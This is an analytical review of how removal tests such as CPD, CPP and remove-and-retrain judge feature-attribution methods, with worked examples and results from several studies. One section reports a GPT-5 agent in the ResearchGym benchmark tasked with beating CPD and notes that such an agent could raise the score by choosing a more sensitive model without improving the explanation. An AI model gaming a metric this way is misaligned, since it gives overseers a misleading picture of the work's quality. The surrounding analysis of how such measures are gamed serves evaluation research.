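The main test of this argument uses MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Jang and colleagues took 22,988 intensive care admissions, each with 32 clinical measurements over 48 hours, and trained a small recurrent network to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They replaced removed values with zeros. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after they removed the top-ranked 10% of points, and the CPD over the first 50 removals.

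| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are recent methods for time series that produce only unsigned scores. TIMING, Jang and colleagues' own variant of Integrated Gradients, keeps random stretches of the series at their real values so that the inputs along the path look more like real data.

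The two Integrated Gradients rows rank the same scores, one by signed value and the other by absolute value. Masking the points with the highest signed scores changed 14.5% of predictions, compared with 2.6% for the highest absolute scores. However, the unsigned ranking did better on CPD. With two classes, any change in one probability causes an equal and opposite change in the other, so the unsigned ranking's CPD of 0.342 means that the predicted probability moved by a total of 0.171 over 50 removals, compared with 0.124 for the signed ranking.

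This matches the four-feature example, but the two columns differ in more than cancellation. One measures how often the predicted class changes, and the other measures how far the probabilities move. They also go to different depths in the ranking, since 50 points are only about 3% of a record's 1,536 values. These differences may explain part of the reversal.

Extrmask and ContraLSP had done well on the established tests, but CPP showed that removing the points they ranked lowest could change the predictions considerably. Jang and colleagues conclude that the two methods tend to give zero importance to features with negative effects, so these features are ranked among the supposedly irrelevant ones.

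### Whether the new measures favour unsigned scores

When contributions simply add up, each removal changes the output by the size of one contribution, so the step-by-step total is the sum of the absolute contributions removed, whatever the order. Removing the features with the largest absolute contributions first gives the highest possible total for every K, and removing the smallest first gives the lowest. A signed ranking therefore can't beat an absolute-value ranking on CPD or CPP, however accurate its scores are.

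Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which gives unsigned rankings another advantage. If every removal lowers the predicted class's probability, the total fall cannot exceed the starting probability. A ranking that mixes positive and negative features can lower and raise the probability many times, and CPD counts every change.

Jang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate the measure in a related way, by using the signs to alternate positive and negative points in the removal order. Suppose a two-class model has four features that contribute +4, +4, −4 and −4 to the logit, so that the probability starts at 0.5. Removing both positive features first takes the probability to 0.018 and then almost to 0, and removing the negative ones brings it back to 0.5. The CPD is about 2.0. If positive and negative removals alternate, each of the four removals moves the probability between 0.5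 and 0.018, and the CPD is about 3.9, even though the features and the sizes of their scores are the same. Jang and colleagues say that signed methods should not use the signs to manipulate the order this way, but the formula does not prevent it.

CPD measures how much the output moves in any direction, which is closer to sensitivity than to support for a class, so it can't show whether signed or unsigned scores are better in general. It is more useful for comparing methods that all rank by absolute value. Among those, the gap between Integrated Gradients (0.342) and TimeX++ (0.027) is hard to dismiss.

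Even then, a method can have a low CPD although masking its top-ranked points changes many predictions. When Jang and colleagues repeated the hospital test with a convolutional network, masking ContraLSP's top 20% of points changed about 42% of predictions, compared with under 10% for unsigned Integrated Gradients. But over the first 50 removals, ContraLSP had a CPD of 0.132, against 0.925 for Integrated Gradients. Someone looking for the measurements that keep a prediction from changing might reasonably prefer ContraLSP here.

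Comparisons with known answers are also mixed. Jang and colleagues tested the methods on two artificial datasets in which they knew which values had determined each label. On Switch-Feature, ContraLSP scored 0.851 for recovering these values and Integrated Gradients scored 0.433, but Integrated Gradients had the higher CPD (0.196 against 0.158). On State, Integrated Gradients beat ContraLSP on both measures. The Switch-Feature disagreement means that a high CPD is not evidence that a method has found the true cause of a label. It does not prove that CPD is wrong, because, as Jang and colleagues point out, a model need not use the values that generated the labels.

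### An AI agent's attempt to raise the measure

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turned the TIMING paper into a research task for AI agents. An agent running on GPT-5 received the datasets, the existing methods and the scoring code, but not TIMING. It had to find a method with a higher CPD. The main dataset, PAM, contains recordings from body-worn sensors during eight physical activities.

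One of the agent's three runs succeeded on part of the task. When the test replaced removed values with averages, the agent's method had a CPD of 0.589, compared with 0.463 for TIMING. When the test used zeros, its CPD was 0.525, below both TIMING (0.602) and ordinary Integrated Gradients (0.573). The agent's method still scored higher when Garikaparthi and colleagues averaged the two results.

The agent's method explains the margin between the logit of the predicted class and that of the class with the next-highest logit. It averages squared Integrated Gradients scores over noisy inputs, as in SmoothGrad-Squared, then smooths the result over time and sets negative scores to zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues say that this last step "directly optimizes for the CPD metric" by avoiding cancellation.

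That explanation is doubtful for two reasons. First, CPD prevents cancellation, so discarding negative scores should usually lower CPD. In the four-feature example, the cutoff turns the scores into 6, 0, 2 and 2, so the top two features total 8 instead of 11. Second, averages of squared scores are never negative, so if the steps ran in the order described, the cutoff removed nothing and the agent's final scores were unsigned.

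The other two runs also used directional scores and did worse than ordinary Integrated Gradients, which has a CPD of 0.448 with average replacement. One kept only positive contributions, without the squaring step, and scored 0.357. The other used a convolutional network and scored 0.180. These results fit the idea that CPD penalises a real cutoff, but the runs differed in too many ways to prove it.

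The model being explained may also have contributed to the successful run's result. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that the agent trained both recurrent and convolutional networks and aggregated their results. CPD depends heavily on the model. On the hospital records, Jang and colleagues measured a CPD for Integrated Gradients of 0.103 on a transformer, 0.342 on the recurrent network and 0.925 on the convolutional one. An agent could therefore raise CPD by choosing a more sensitive model, without improving the explanation.

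### How other studies rank the features they remove

Removal tests with the same name often treat the sign differently. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores the tokens in a language model's prompt. It ranks them by their signed scores for one deletion test, RISE, but first sets negative scores to zero for another, MAS. The two rankings agree for tokens with positive scores. RISE then removes the remaining tokens from the weakest negative score to the strongest, while MAS treats them as tied.

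Sarpong and Commey's definition of a deletion test leaves the removal order unclear. In their text, the test removes features in decreasing order of attribution, but a figure caption gives the order as decreasing attribution magnitude. In the four-feature example, the feature with a contribution of −5 comes last when features are ordered by attribution and second when they are ordered by magnitude.

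Some tests measure only the size of the change in output, not its direction. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masks parts of a sales history from most to least important and tracks how much the forecast changes. Across 30 series, masking in this order changed the forecast significantly faster than masking in a random order. Measuring size makes sense for a forecast, which has no predicted class to support or oppose, but features with opposite signs can still cancel out if each new forecast is compared with the original. In the four-feature example, the change from the original output would be 6 after removing the +6 feature, then fall to 1 after also removing the −5 feature.

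### Testing positive and negative scores separately

Removing positive and negative features in separate trials avoids cancellation without discarding the sign. In the four-feature example, if the signs are correct, removing the positive features should lower the output and removing the negative one should raise it, so the trials also test the signs.

*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, tests this prediction for positive scores. It masks high-scoring words, which should lower the predicted probability of dementia, then restores them, which should raise it. It also reports each word's average signed score and average absolute score, so that readers can see when positive and negative scores cancel out across the word's occurrences.

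In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) test both the positive and the negative scores that their time-series classifier gives every point. Each segment of the series adds to many entries of a matrix, from which the network computes the class logits. The method sorts these additions by whether they raise or lower the predicted class's logit, and totals each group separately. A segment that adds 3 to the logit through one entry and subtracts 3 through another therefore keeps two non-zero scores, whereas a signed sum would give it zero.

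For positive scores, Pandey and colleagues retrain models on only the top-ranked points and measure accuracy. For negative scores, they mask the 2% or 5% of points with the strongest negative scores and expect the predicted class's logit to rise. The results for 2% were:

| Points masked | EEG (sleep stages) | Audio (animal sounds) | FordA (machine faults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
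| Integrated Gradients' most negative | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| TimeSliver's most negative | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.02 |

The EEG result supports the negative scores, because the logit rose, whereas it fell under random masking. However, the spread (0.22) was almost as large as the rise. On audio and FordA, the changes were close to zero, which Pandey and colleagues take to mean that most of these samples contain no negative points.

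For audio, the random baseline suggests another explanation. Masking random points lowered the logit by 0.25, perhaps because the gaps themselves disturb the model, while masking TimeSliver's negative points lowered it by 0.07. The negative scores may therefore have identified real opposing evidence, whose removal offset most of the damage from masking. However, the difference between the two results is 0.18 and each has a spread of about 0.2, so both explanations remain possible.

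Pandey and colleagues also replaced the separate positive and negative totals with absolute values. Their measure of explanation quality fell by 13%, because points with equal and opposite effects got the same score. This result is a good reason to keep the sign when the aim is to find evidence for the predicted class, but it is weak evidence about sensitivity, which does not depend on the direction of an effect.

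Testing positive and negative features separately produces two rankings, and neither directly shows whether a strong negative feature matters more than a weak positive one. To find out, researchers still have to compare how much the output changes when each feature is removed.

### When the score comes from the loss

A signed removal test can also go wrong because of a sign convention. Some methods compute the gradient of the loss, the number that training tries to make small, instead of the gradient of a class output. For a classifier the loss is usually L = −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to a feature x is

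∂L/∂x = −(1/p) × ∂p/∂x

Since p is positive, the two gradients always have opposite signs, so a feature that raises the probability of the correct class has a negative loss gradient. Ranking loss gradients from highest to lowest, as if they were class gradients, therefore starts with the features that count against the correct class. In the four-feature example, reversing the signs puts the −5 feature first, and removing it raises the output from 5 to 10.

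Models with a single output need extra care because whether the loss gradient and the output's gradient have the same sign depends on the correct class. For example, a singing detector might output the probability that a clip contains a voice. The two gradients have opposite signs for clips with singing. They have the same sign for clips without singing, because the correct class is then "no voice", whose probability falls as the output rises.

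Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, ran removal tests with loss gradients on such a singing detector and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ranked the negative gradients highest, as the formula requires. They then removed features from either end of the ranking, replacing them with the dataset average, and compared raw gradients, absolute gradients and gradient × input. On a model that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, removing the highest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy as follows:

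| Share of pixels removed | Absolute gradient | Signed gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.5% | 74.1% | 56.6% |
| 30% | 67.1% | 43.5% | 22.0% |
| 90% | 53.7% | 34.8% | 20.4% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy fell to roughly that level when features were removed by absolute gradient, as expected if the test removed evidence for both digits. It fell far below that level when features were removed by signed score, because this took away the evidence for the correct digit and left the evidence against it, so the model consistently chose the wrong digit.

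Removing the lowest-ranked features had the opposite effect, and at some removal levels both the singing detector and the digit models did better than on complete inputs. Removing the 10% of pixels ranked lowest by signed gradient raised the accuracy of a model for all ten digits from 99.03% to 99.6%, cutting its errors by more than half. When the pixels were ranked by absolute gradient instead, accuracy stayed at 99.0%. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the sign matters for ranking, which they find counter-intuitive if the sign only indicates a direction.

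The use of the correct label to compute the loss helps explain the improvement. A signed loss gradient identifies the features that push the model away from that label, and the test then removes them. This method can't improve a classifier in real use, because ranking the features requires the label that the classifier is supposed to predict.

In a two-class problem, this advantage comes entirely from the sign. Changing the label from 0 to 1 reverses the sign of every loss gradient and scales them all by the same factor. This reverses the signed ranking but leaves the ranking by absolute value unchanged, so the absolute ranking cannot reveal the label. When Subramanian and colleagues removed all but the two highest-ranked of the 784 pixels, accuracy was 99.5% with signed gradients and 99.9% with gradient × input. With absolute gradients it was still 97.5%, so two well-chosen pixels are nearly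 enough to tell the digits apart even without help from the label.

These results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Replacing them with the brightest value instead of the average reversed the effects of removing the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels.

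## Why features with negative scores can carry information about the class

Evidence against one class is often evidence for another. If stripes lower a classifier's output for "tiger" because they suggest "zebra", they get a negative score for "tiger" but still distinguish both animals from elephants. Cai and colleagues use this idea to explain why several common attribution methods did worse than random removal in an influential test.

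### The remove-and-retrain test

Ordinary removal tests give a model inputs unlike anything it saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution score and replace the top-ranked share with the average value for each colour channel. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the ranking is good, replacing these pixels should remove the information the network needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

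When a random 90% of pixels were removed from ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on complete images had an accuracy of about 0.5%, while networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for this effect.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three sets of photographs, and trained five networks for each setting. The table gives the average accuracy (%) with 90% of pixels removed.

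| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |

Removing pixels ranked by gradient or by Integrated Gradients did less damage than removing them at random, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. This is puzzling because both methods, unlike a random ranking, use the trained network's weights.

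Both rankings kept the sign, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared discards it. Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking the absolute value, and the methods then did slightly better than random. They concluded that "a negative signal may be just as important" as a positive one. But squaring alone did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared, so discarding the sign can explain only part of SmoothGrad-Squared's advantage.

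Their full results contain a stronger clue. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. Together, the two tests measure how well a network can learn from either end of a ranking. The next table gives the results of both tests for Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image.

| Pixels that remain | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% by signed score | 83.27 | 65.36 |
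| Lowest 10% by signed score | 82.90 | 64.54 |
| Lowest 10%, scores squared before averaging | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| Random 10% | 68.37 | 38.12 |

Networks trained on only the tenth of pixels with the lowest signed scores learned to recognise birds almost as well as networks trained on the highest-scoring tenth or on complete photographs. The pixels with the smallest squared scores were nearly useless. The lowest tenth by signed score probably consists mostly of pixels with strongly negative scores. If so, those pixels carry a great deal of information about the class.

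### Evidence that two classes share

According to Cai and colleagues, ROAR assumes that a good ranking finds everything relevant to the task, so that the remaining pixels carry almost no information about the class. They argue that this can fail because the model may not have learned some useful features, or may not use some because others carry the same information. Their main reason is that removing features from the highest score down leaves those with negative scores in place, and these can also carry information about the class.

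Their argument uses mutual information, written I(S; y), which measures how much knowing a set of features S reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to class y. It is zero if S says nothing about y. They consider two separate sets of features, S₁ and S₂, and a rival class y*. S₁ is the primary evidence for y and S₂ the secondary evidence if

I(S₁; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂; y*) > I(S₂; y)

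S₂ carries some information about y, but less than S₁ does, and it carries more about the rival class. The paper's first theorem is that S₂ becomes more informative about y after signed removal.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, 100 for each of ten animals, and stripes are visible in all 100 zebra photographs, 50 of the tiger photographs and no others. A striped photograph then has a one in three chance of showing a tiger, compared with one in ten for the whole dataset. This is true even if stripes score high for "zebra" in the zebra photographs and negative for "tiger" in the tiger photographs.

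Removing features from the highest score down deletes the stripes from every zebra and leaves them only on the 50 tigers, so stripes now identify a tiger with certainty. The mutual information between stripes and "tiger" rises from 0.057 to 0.186 bits. A retrained network can use this rule, so its accuracy stays high even if the original ranking was correct.

Cai and colleagues show a similar result in MNIST digits. After they removed 90% of the pixels by signed score, the remaining negative pixels in a 7 formed a 1, and those in a 9 formed a 4.

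### What the proof requires

The labels do not change when pixels are removed, so the proof only has to show that S₂ leaves less uncertainty about y than before. Let p be the share of all images that contain S₂, α the share of those images that belong to y, and γ the share of all images that belong to y. Cai and colleagues arrive at a fall in uncertainty of about

−[αp log α + (1 − α)p log(1 − α) + (1 − α)p log((1 − p)/(1 − γ))]

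The first two terms are the uncertainty between y and y* when S₂ is present. This uncertainty disappears because S₂ no longer occurs in y*. All three terms inside the brackets are negative, so the decrease is positive.

This derivation has several conditions:

- S₂ is either present or absent, and only y and y* share it.
- The classes are equally common.
- Removal deletes S₂ from every image of y* and from no image of y.
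- More images contain S₂ than belong to y (p > γ).
- A first-order approximation is accurate enough, meaning that the terms it drops are small.

When more than two classes share a feature, Cai and colleagues divide the classes into those where the feature scores positive and those where it scores negative, and apply the same reasoning to the negative group.

The third condition assumes much of what needs explaining. Secondary evidence can have a negative score, but the definition does not guarantee one. For example, stripes in a photograph make "tiger" more likely if the alternative is "elephant", and count against "tiger" only if the main alternative is "zebra".

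A feature can be shared between classes without meeting the fourth condition, although the proof suggests otherwise. With ten equally sized classes, a feature found in 30% of the images of two classes appears in only 6% of all images, fewer than the 10% that belong to y.

The approximation can also reverse the result. For example, a dataset might contain 100 photographs each of tigers, zebras and elephants, with stripes visible on every zebra but only five tigers. All the other conditions still hold. Stripes carry 0.172 bits of information about the class "tiger", because a striped animal is almost never a tiger. Removing the stripes from the zebras reduces this to 0.027 bits, because although the five striped tigers are now easy to identify, the other 95 are harder to tell from zebras.

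The theorem's conclusion holds when S₂ is more common among images of y than among all other images combined. The ten-animal example meets this condition, since half the tigers have stripes but only 100 of the 900 other animals do. The condition is probably often met in datasets with many classes, where a feature shared by two classes is rare overall.

### The two-class case

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) had already warned that retraining could mislead. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, they considered including retraining tests among their 21 measures of explanation quality but left them out for this reason. In 2020 they added that a retrained model can switch its dependence among correlated features. If a test removes a measurement that the original model relied on, the retrained model can rely on a correlated one instead.

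Cai and colleagues say their theorem generalises this "information swapping", which they say Lundberg and colleagues raised for binary classification, to many classes. But the two mechanisms differ, because swapping between correlated features can happen when every score is positive, while the theorem applies only when a feature has a positive score for one class and a negative score for another.

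The definition of secondary evidence also excludes problems with only two classes. If cat and dog are the only classes, knowing whether an image shows a cat is the same as knowing whether it shows a dog. Every feature is then equally informative about both, so the second part of the definition, I(S₂; y*) > I(S₂; y), can never hold.

Features with negative scores can still carry information about the class in a two-class problem. Suppose 80% of cats and 20% of dogs in a balanced dataset have pointed ears. Signed removal deletes the ears from the cats but leaves them on the dogs, where their score is negative. The original model treated pointed ears as evidence for a cat, but now only dogs have them, so the retrained model treats them as evidence for a dog. Their information about the class falls from 0.278 to 0.108 bits.

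### Features that raise a logit but lower the probability

According to Cai and colleagues' second theorem, a feature that supports a class can have a negative score for that class because the softmax function makes each class's probability depend on all the logits.

Suppose classes A, B and C have equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.333. A feature then adds 1 to A's logit, 2 to B's and nothing to C's. This multiplies the three terms in the softmax by e (about 2.72), e² (about 7.39) and 1.

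| Class | Added to logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| B | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 |

The feature contributes +1 to A's logit but −0.089 to A's probability. A and C were equally likely before, and the feature makes A e (about 2.72) times as likely as C. The negative score for A's probability doesn't show this, because A gains less over C than it loses to B.

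Cai and colleagues call such a feature a "weak positive contributor". If ξₖ is the amount that the feature adds to the logit of class k, the condition for class y is

1 < exp(ξ_y) < weighted average of exp(ξₖ) over the other classes

Each rival's weight is its share of the rivals' total probability without the feature. In the example, B and C have equal weights, so their average is (7.39 + 1)/2 = 4.19, which is more than A's 2.72.

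The proof compares y's probability with and without the feature. Let uₖ be the exponential of class k's logit without the feature. The probability of y falls if

u_y exp(ξ_y) / Σₖ uₖ exp(ξₖ) < u_y / Σₖ uₖ

If we multiply out and cancel the term for y, which appears on both sides, we get the right-hand half of the condition. The left-hand half only means that the feature raises y's logit.

Unlike the first theorem, this one needs no approximation, but it assumes that there is a perfect way to remove the feature. It defines a contribution as the change in the logit from adding the feature to all the others. Integrated Gradients may give a different number. But the theorem concerns the model's true behaviour, so an accurate method that explains probabilities should give these features negative scores.

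The sign also depends on the rest of the image. If other features had already lowered B's logit by 5, the same feature would raise A's probability from 0.498 to 0.721. It would change the three logits by the same amounts as before, but B's logit would be too low to affect A's probability much.

Explaining the logit removes this cause of negative scores, but a network can also learn to lower the "tiger" logit directly when it detects stripes. The sign of a logit contribution is also ambiguous, because subtracting 2 from all three effects in the table makes A's negative without changing any probability. The subtraction doesn't change the comparison between classes, since the feature still raises the odds of A over C by a factor of e.

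### Removing by absolute score, keeping and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy for ROAR is to remove pixels in order of absolute score, so that strongly negative pixels are removed too. Cai and colleagues report full retraining with this order only in an illustration built around a photograph labelled "kite". In that illustration, accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels was 6% lower than with random removal, as one would expect if the negative pixels had been leaking information about the class.

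They put more weight on keeping the top-ranked pixels, which requires those pixels to be useful but allows the others to be useful too. They also propose reducing computation by fine-tuning the original network instead of training a new one.

| Test | Ranking | What the test trains | Training images used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | Signed | Whole network, from scratch | All |
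| Remove by absolute score and retrain | Absolute | Whole network, from scratch | All |
| Keep and retrain | Signed | Whole network, from scratch | All |
| Keep and fine-tune | Signed | Whole network, from its original weights | 20% |
| Keep and tune the last layer | Signed | Last layer only | 10% |
| Remove by absolute score and tune the last layer | Absolute | Last layer only | 10% |

Tuning the last layer with a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training rounds is about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

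Cai and colleagues ran most of these tests on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNet-B0 for STL-10. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals. The original networks classified 99.0%, 94.4% and 80.9% of images correctly. The next table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, averaged over five runs.

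| Test | Dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain (lower is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
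| Keep, last layer only (higher is better) | MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |
| Remove by absolute score, last layer only (lower is better) | MNIST | 32.9 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

In the first three rows, every method did worse than random removal, which reproduces Hooker and colleagues' puzzle. In the keep tests, every method beat random, and Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. It also came first when Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network.

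SmoothGrad's results on CIFAR-10 show that the lowest-ranked pixels in a signed ranking can carry information about the class. Networks trained on the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels reached 84.2% accuracy, slightly above the 83.5% reached with the highest-ranked tenth. With Integrated Gradients, the highest-ranked tenth gave better accuracy on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues suggest comparing the two ends of the ranking to check the signs, because positive features should support a decision more directly than negative ones.

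Removal by absolute score gave mixed results. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy to 11.35%, the accuracy a network would get by answering "1" for every test image. On CIFAR-10, all three methods did slightly worse than random removal, so dropping the sign did not solve the problem there.

Cai and colleagues summarize the results over removal levels from 10% to 90% by the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing pixels (higher is better), the same measure they use in their Swin comparison. Both curves come from the tests that tune only the last layer.

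| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet-B0 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |

Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. On ImageNet, it scored 20.73 on ResNet50 and 15.59 on Swin, so it avoided most of the failure of Integrated Gradients.

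Cai and colleagues treat the strong results for Integrated Gradients as support for the new tests, because theory had led them to expect the method to perform best. This reasoning is partly circular. The tests also favour Integrated Gradients because they replace removed pixels with the same baseline that the method uses to compute its scores.

Hooker and colleagues rejected keeping pixels as a test, calling it "a poor discriminator between estimators". Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR only looked better at separating methods because the comparison mixed signed scores, which leak information, with squared scores, which leak less. Hooker and colleagues' own results partly support this. On Birdsnap, accuracy with a tenth of the pixels kept varied fairly widely, from 37% for a random ranking to 65% for the best method.

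### Information in the data and use by the model

A retrained network's accuracy measures what it can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original model responded to. Suppose a model recognises tigers by their stripes alone, and all the tiger photographs also carry the same photographer's watermark. If researchers delete the stripes and train a new model, it can learn the watermark and do just as well, even though the watermark had no effect on the original model's outputs.

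Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the scores. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable when accuracy falls, but the puzzle concerns accuracy that stays high, which is little evidence about the original model. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR to test its own method, describes the test as indicating the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model.

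Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove with a small example in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that even a fall in accuracy can mislead. The features are two coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. A set of scores marks one coin or the other as important, depending on the model. Replacing those scores with a fixed ranking that always puts the first coin on top improves the ROAR result, because ROAR then removes the first coin every time and the label becomes impossible to predict. But the new ranking is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them.

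They found a similar effect on real photographs. Blurring a finished map of scores can't add information about the model, but in 76 of 81 comparisons it lowered the retrained network's accuracy, which counts as a better ROAR result. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Deleting 90% of the pixels at random from photographs of birds reduced accuracy only to 62%, because neighbouring pixels are similar and the remaining ones still outline the bird. Deleting a single random rectangle of the same size reduced it to 5%.

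This offers another explanation for the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues noticed seemed to remove whole objects. Removing a compact patch lowers accuracy a lot, even though keeping only that patch preserves relatively little, and the method's ImageNet results fit this pattern. Removing its top 90% of pixels cut accuracy to 11.09%, but keeping its top 10% gave 63.25%, no better than the 63.60% for random pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with those of the two best methods in its comparison.

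Song and colleagues mostly used squared scores, which discard the sign, and blurring still had an effect. The sign and the shape of the removed area probably both affect Hooker and colleagues' results, but neither study measures how much each contributes.

The first theorem describes a change in the data. In the ten-animal example, stripes identify tigers only because the test deleted them from the zebras. Stripes were evidence for "zebra" in the original network and became conclusive evidence for "tiger" after retraining. If the signed scores are accurate, the original network responded to stripes, but the theorem assumes this and retraining cannot confirm it.

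Keep tests have the same weakness in reverse. Keeping the high-scoring pixels leaves stripes on the zebras and deletes them from the tigers, so stripes now identify zebras perfectly. Their information about that class rises from 0.331 to 0.469 bits, the maximum possible. Because the scores refer to each image's own class, choosing pixels by score adds information about the label to the image. This may explain some of the 99% accuracy on MNIST after keeping only a tenth of the pixels.

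### Freezing the hidden layers

Cai and colleagues answer the objection by training only the last layer. The hidden layers keep their original weights and turn the altered image into internal features, and the new last layer learns to assign classes from those features. Because the hidden layers are frozen, they cannot learn to use pixels they previously ignored, so information they never picked up, such as the watermark, cannot help the new last layer.

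This brings the test closer to the original model but only partly answers the objection. If the hidden layers detect stripes, a new last layer can still learn that stripes now mean "tiger". The hidden layers may also detect things that the original last layer gave no weight to. High accuracy therefore shows that the information reaches the last layer, but not that the original output depended on it.

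The ImageNet results with frozen hidden layers provide more direct evidence about negative scores. When Cai and colleagues removed only 10% of the pixels in the keep test, they removed those with the lowest signed scores, which for gradients are almost certainly negative. The table compares this with removing the 10% with the largest absolute scores. ResNet50's accuracy was 76.13% on complete images and 60.92% after random removal.

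| Pixels removed | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% by signed score | 53.80 | 50.53 | 63.22 |
| Largest 10% by absolute score | 55.24 | 48.49 | 50.65 |

For the gradient and SmoothGrad, removing the pixels with the most negative scores did about as much damage as removing those with the largest absolute scores, and clearly more than removing random pixels. The pattern was similar on Swin. The frozen layers evidently depend on these pixels, so ranking them last would be a mistake when measuring sensitivity.

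With Integrated Gradients, removing the lowest-scoring pixels did slightly less damage than removing random pixels. Removing negative contributions should help the network choose the right class, so this result doesn't show that the network ignored those pixels.

Measuring the original model's response requires leaving its weights unchanged. Lundberg and colleagues' 21 measures do this, mostly for models built from decision trees. Separate tests keep or remove features with positive scores, negative scores and large absolute scores. The tests of positive and negative features record whether the output rises or falls, while the tests based on absolute scores record accuracy, because removing features by absolute score isn't meant to push the output in either direction.

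Without retraining, the model again faces unfamiliar inputs. Lundberg and colleagues repeat each test with three kinds of replacement: the feature's average, values from random training examples, and estimates based on the remaining features. The estimates keep the inputs realistic, so a patient marked as anaemic doesn't end up with a normal red blood cell measurement. But they also reward methods that give high scores to features merely correlated with the ones the model uses.

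## Noise-cancelling, redundant and interacting features: tests with known answers

A feature with a negative or low score can matter for reasons other than being evidence for a rival class. It may cancel noise in another feature, duplicate another feature's information, or affect the output only in combination with others. These cases are hard to study in photographs because nobody knows which role each pixel plays. Researchers therefore use small artificial problems in which they set each feature's role in advance.

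### A feature that cancels noise

Suppose one sensor picks up a signal s plus noise n, and a second sensor picks up only the noise, so x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. It contains no information about s by itself, but it improves the prediction of s by cancelling the noise in x₁.

The table shows four equally likely samples in which s is 1 or −1 and n is 3 or −3. The contributions are relative to an all-zeros baseline.

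| s | n | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

x₂ always has a weight of −1, but its contribution changes sign with the noise. Its average signed contribution is 0 and its average absolute contribution is 3. The average absolute contribution of x₁ is also 3, so the two sensors rank as equally important by absolute score.

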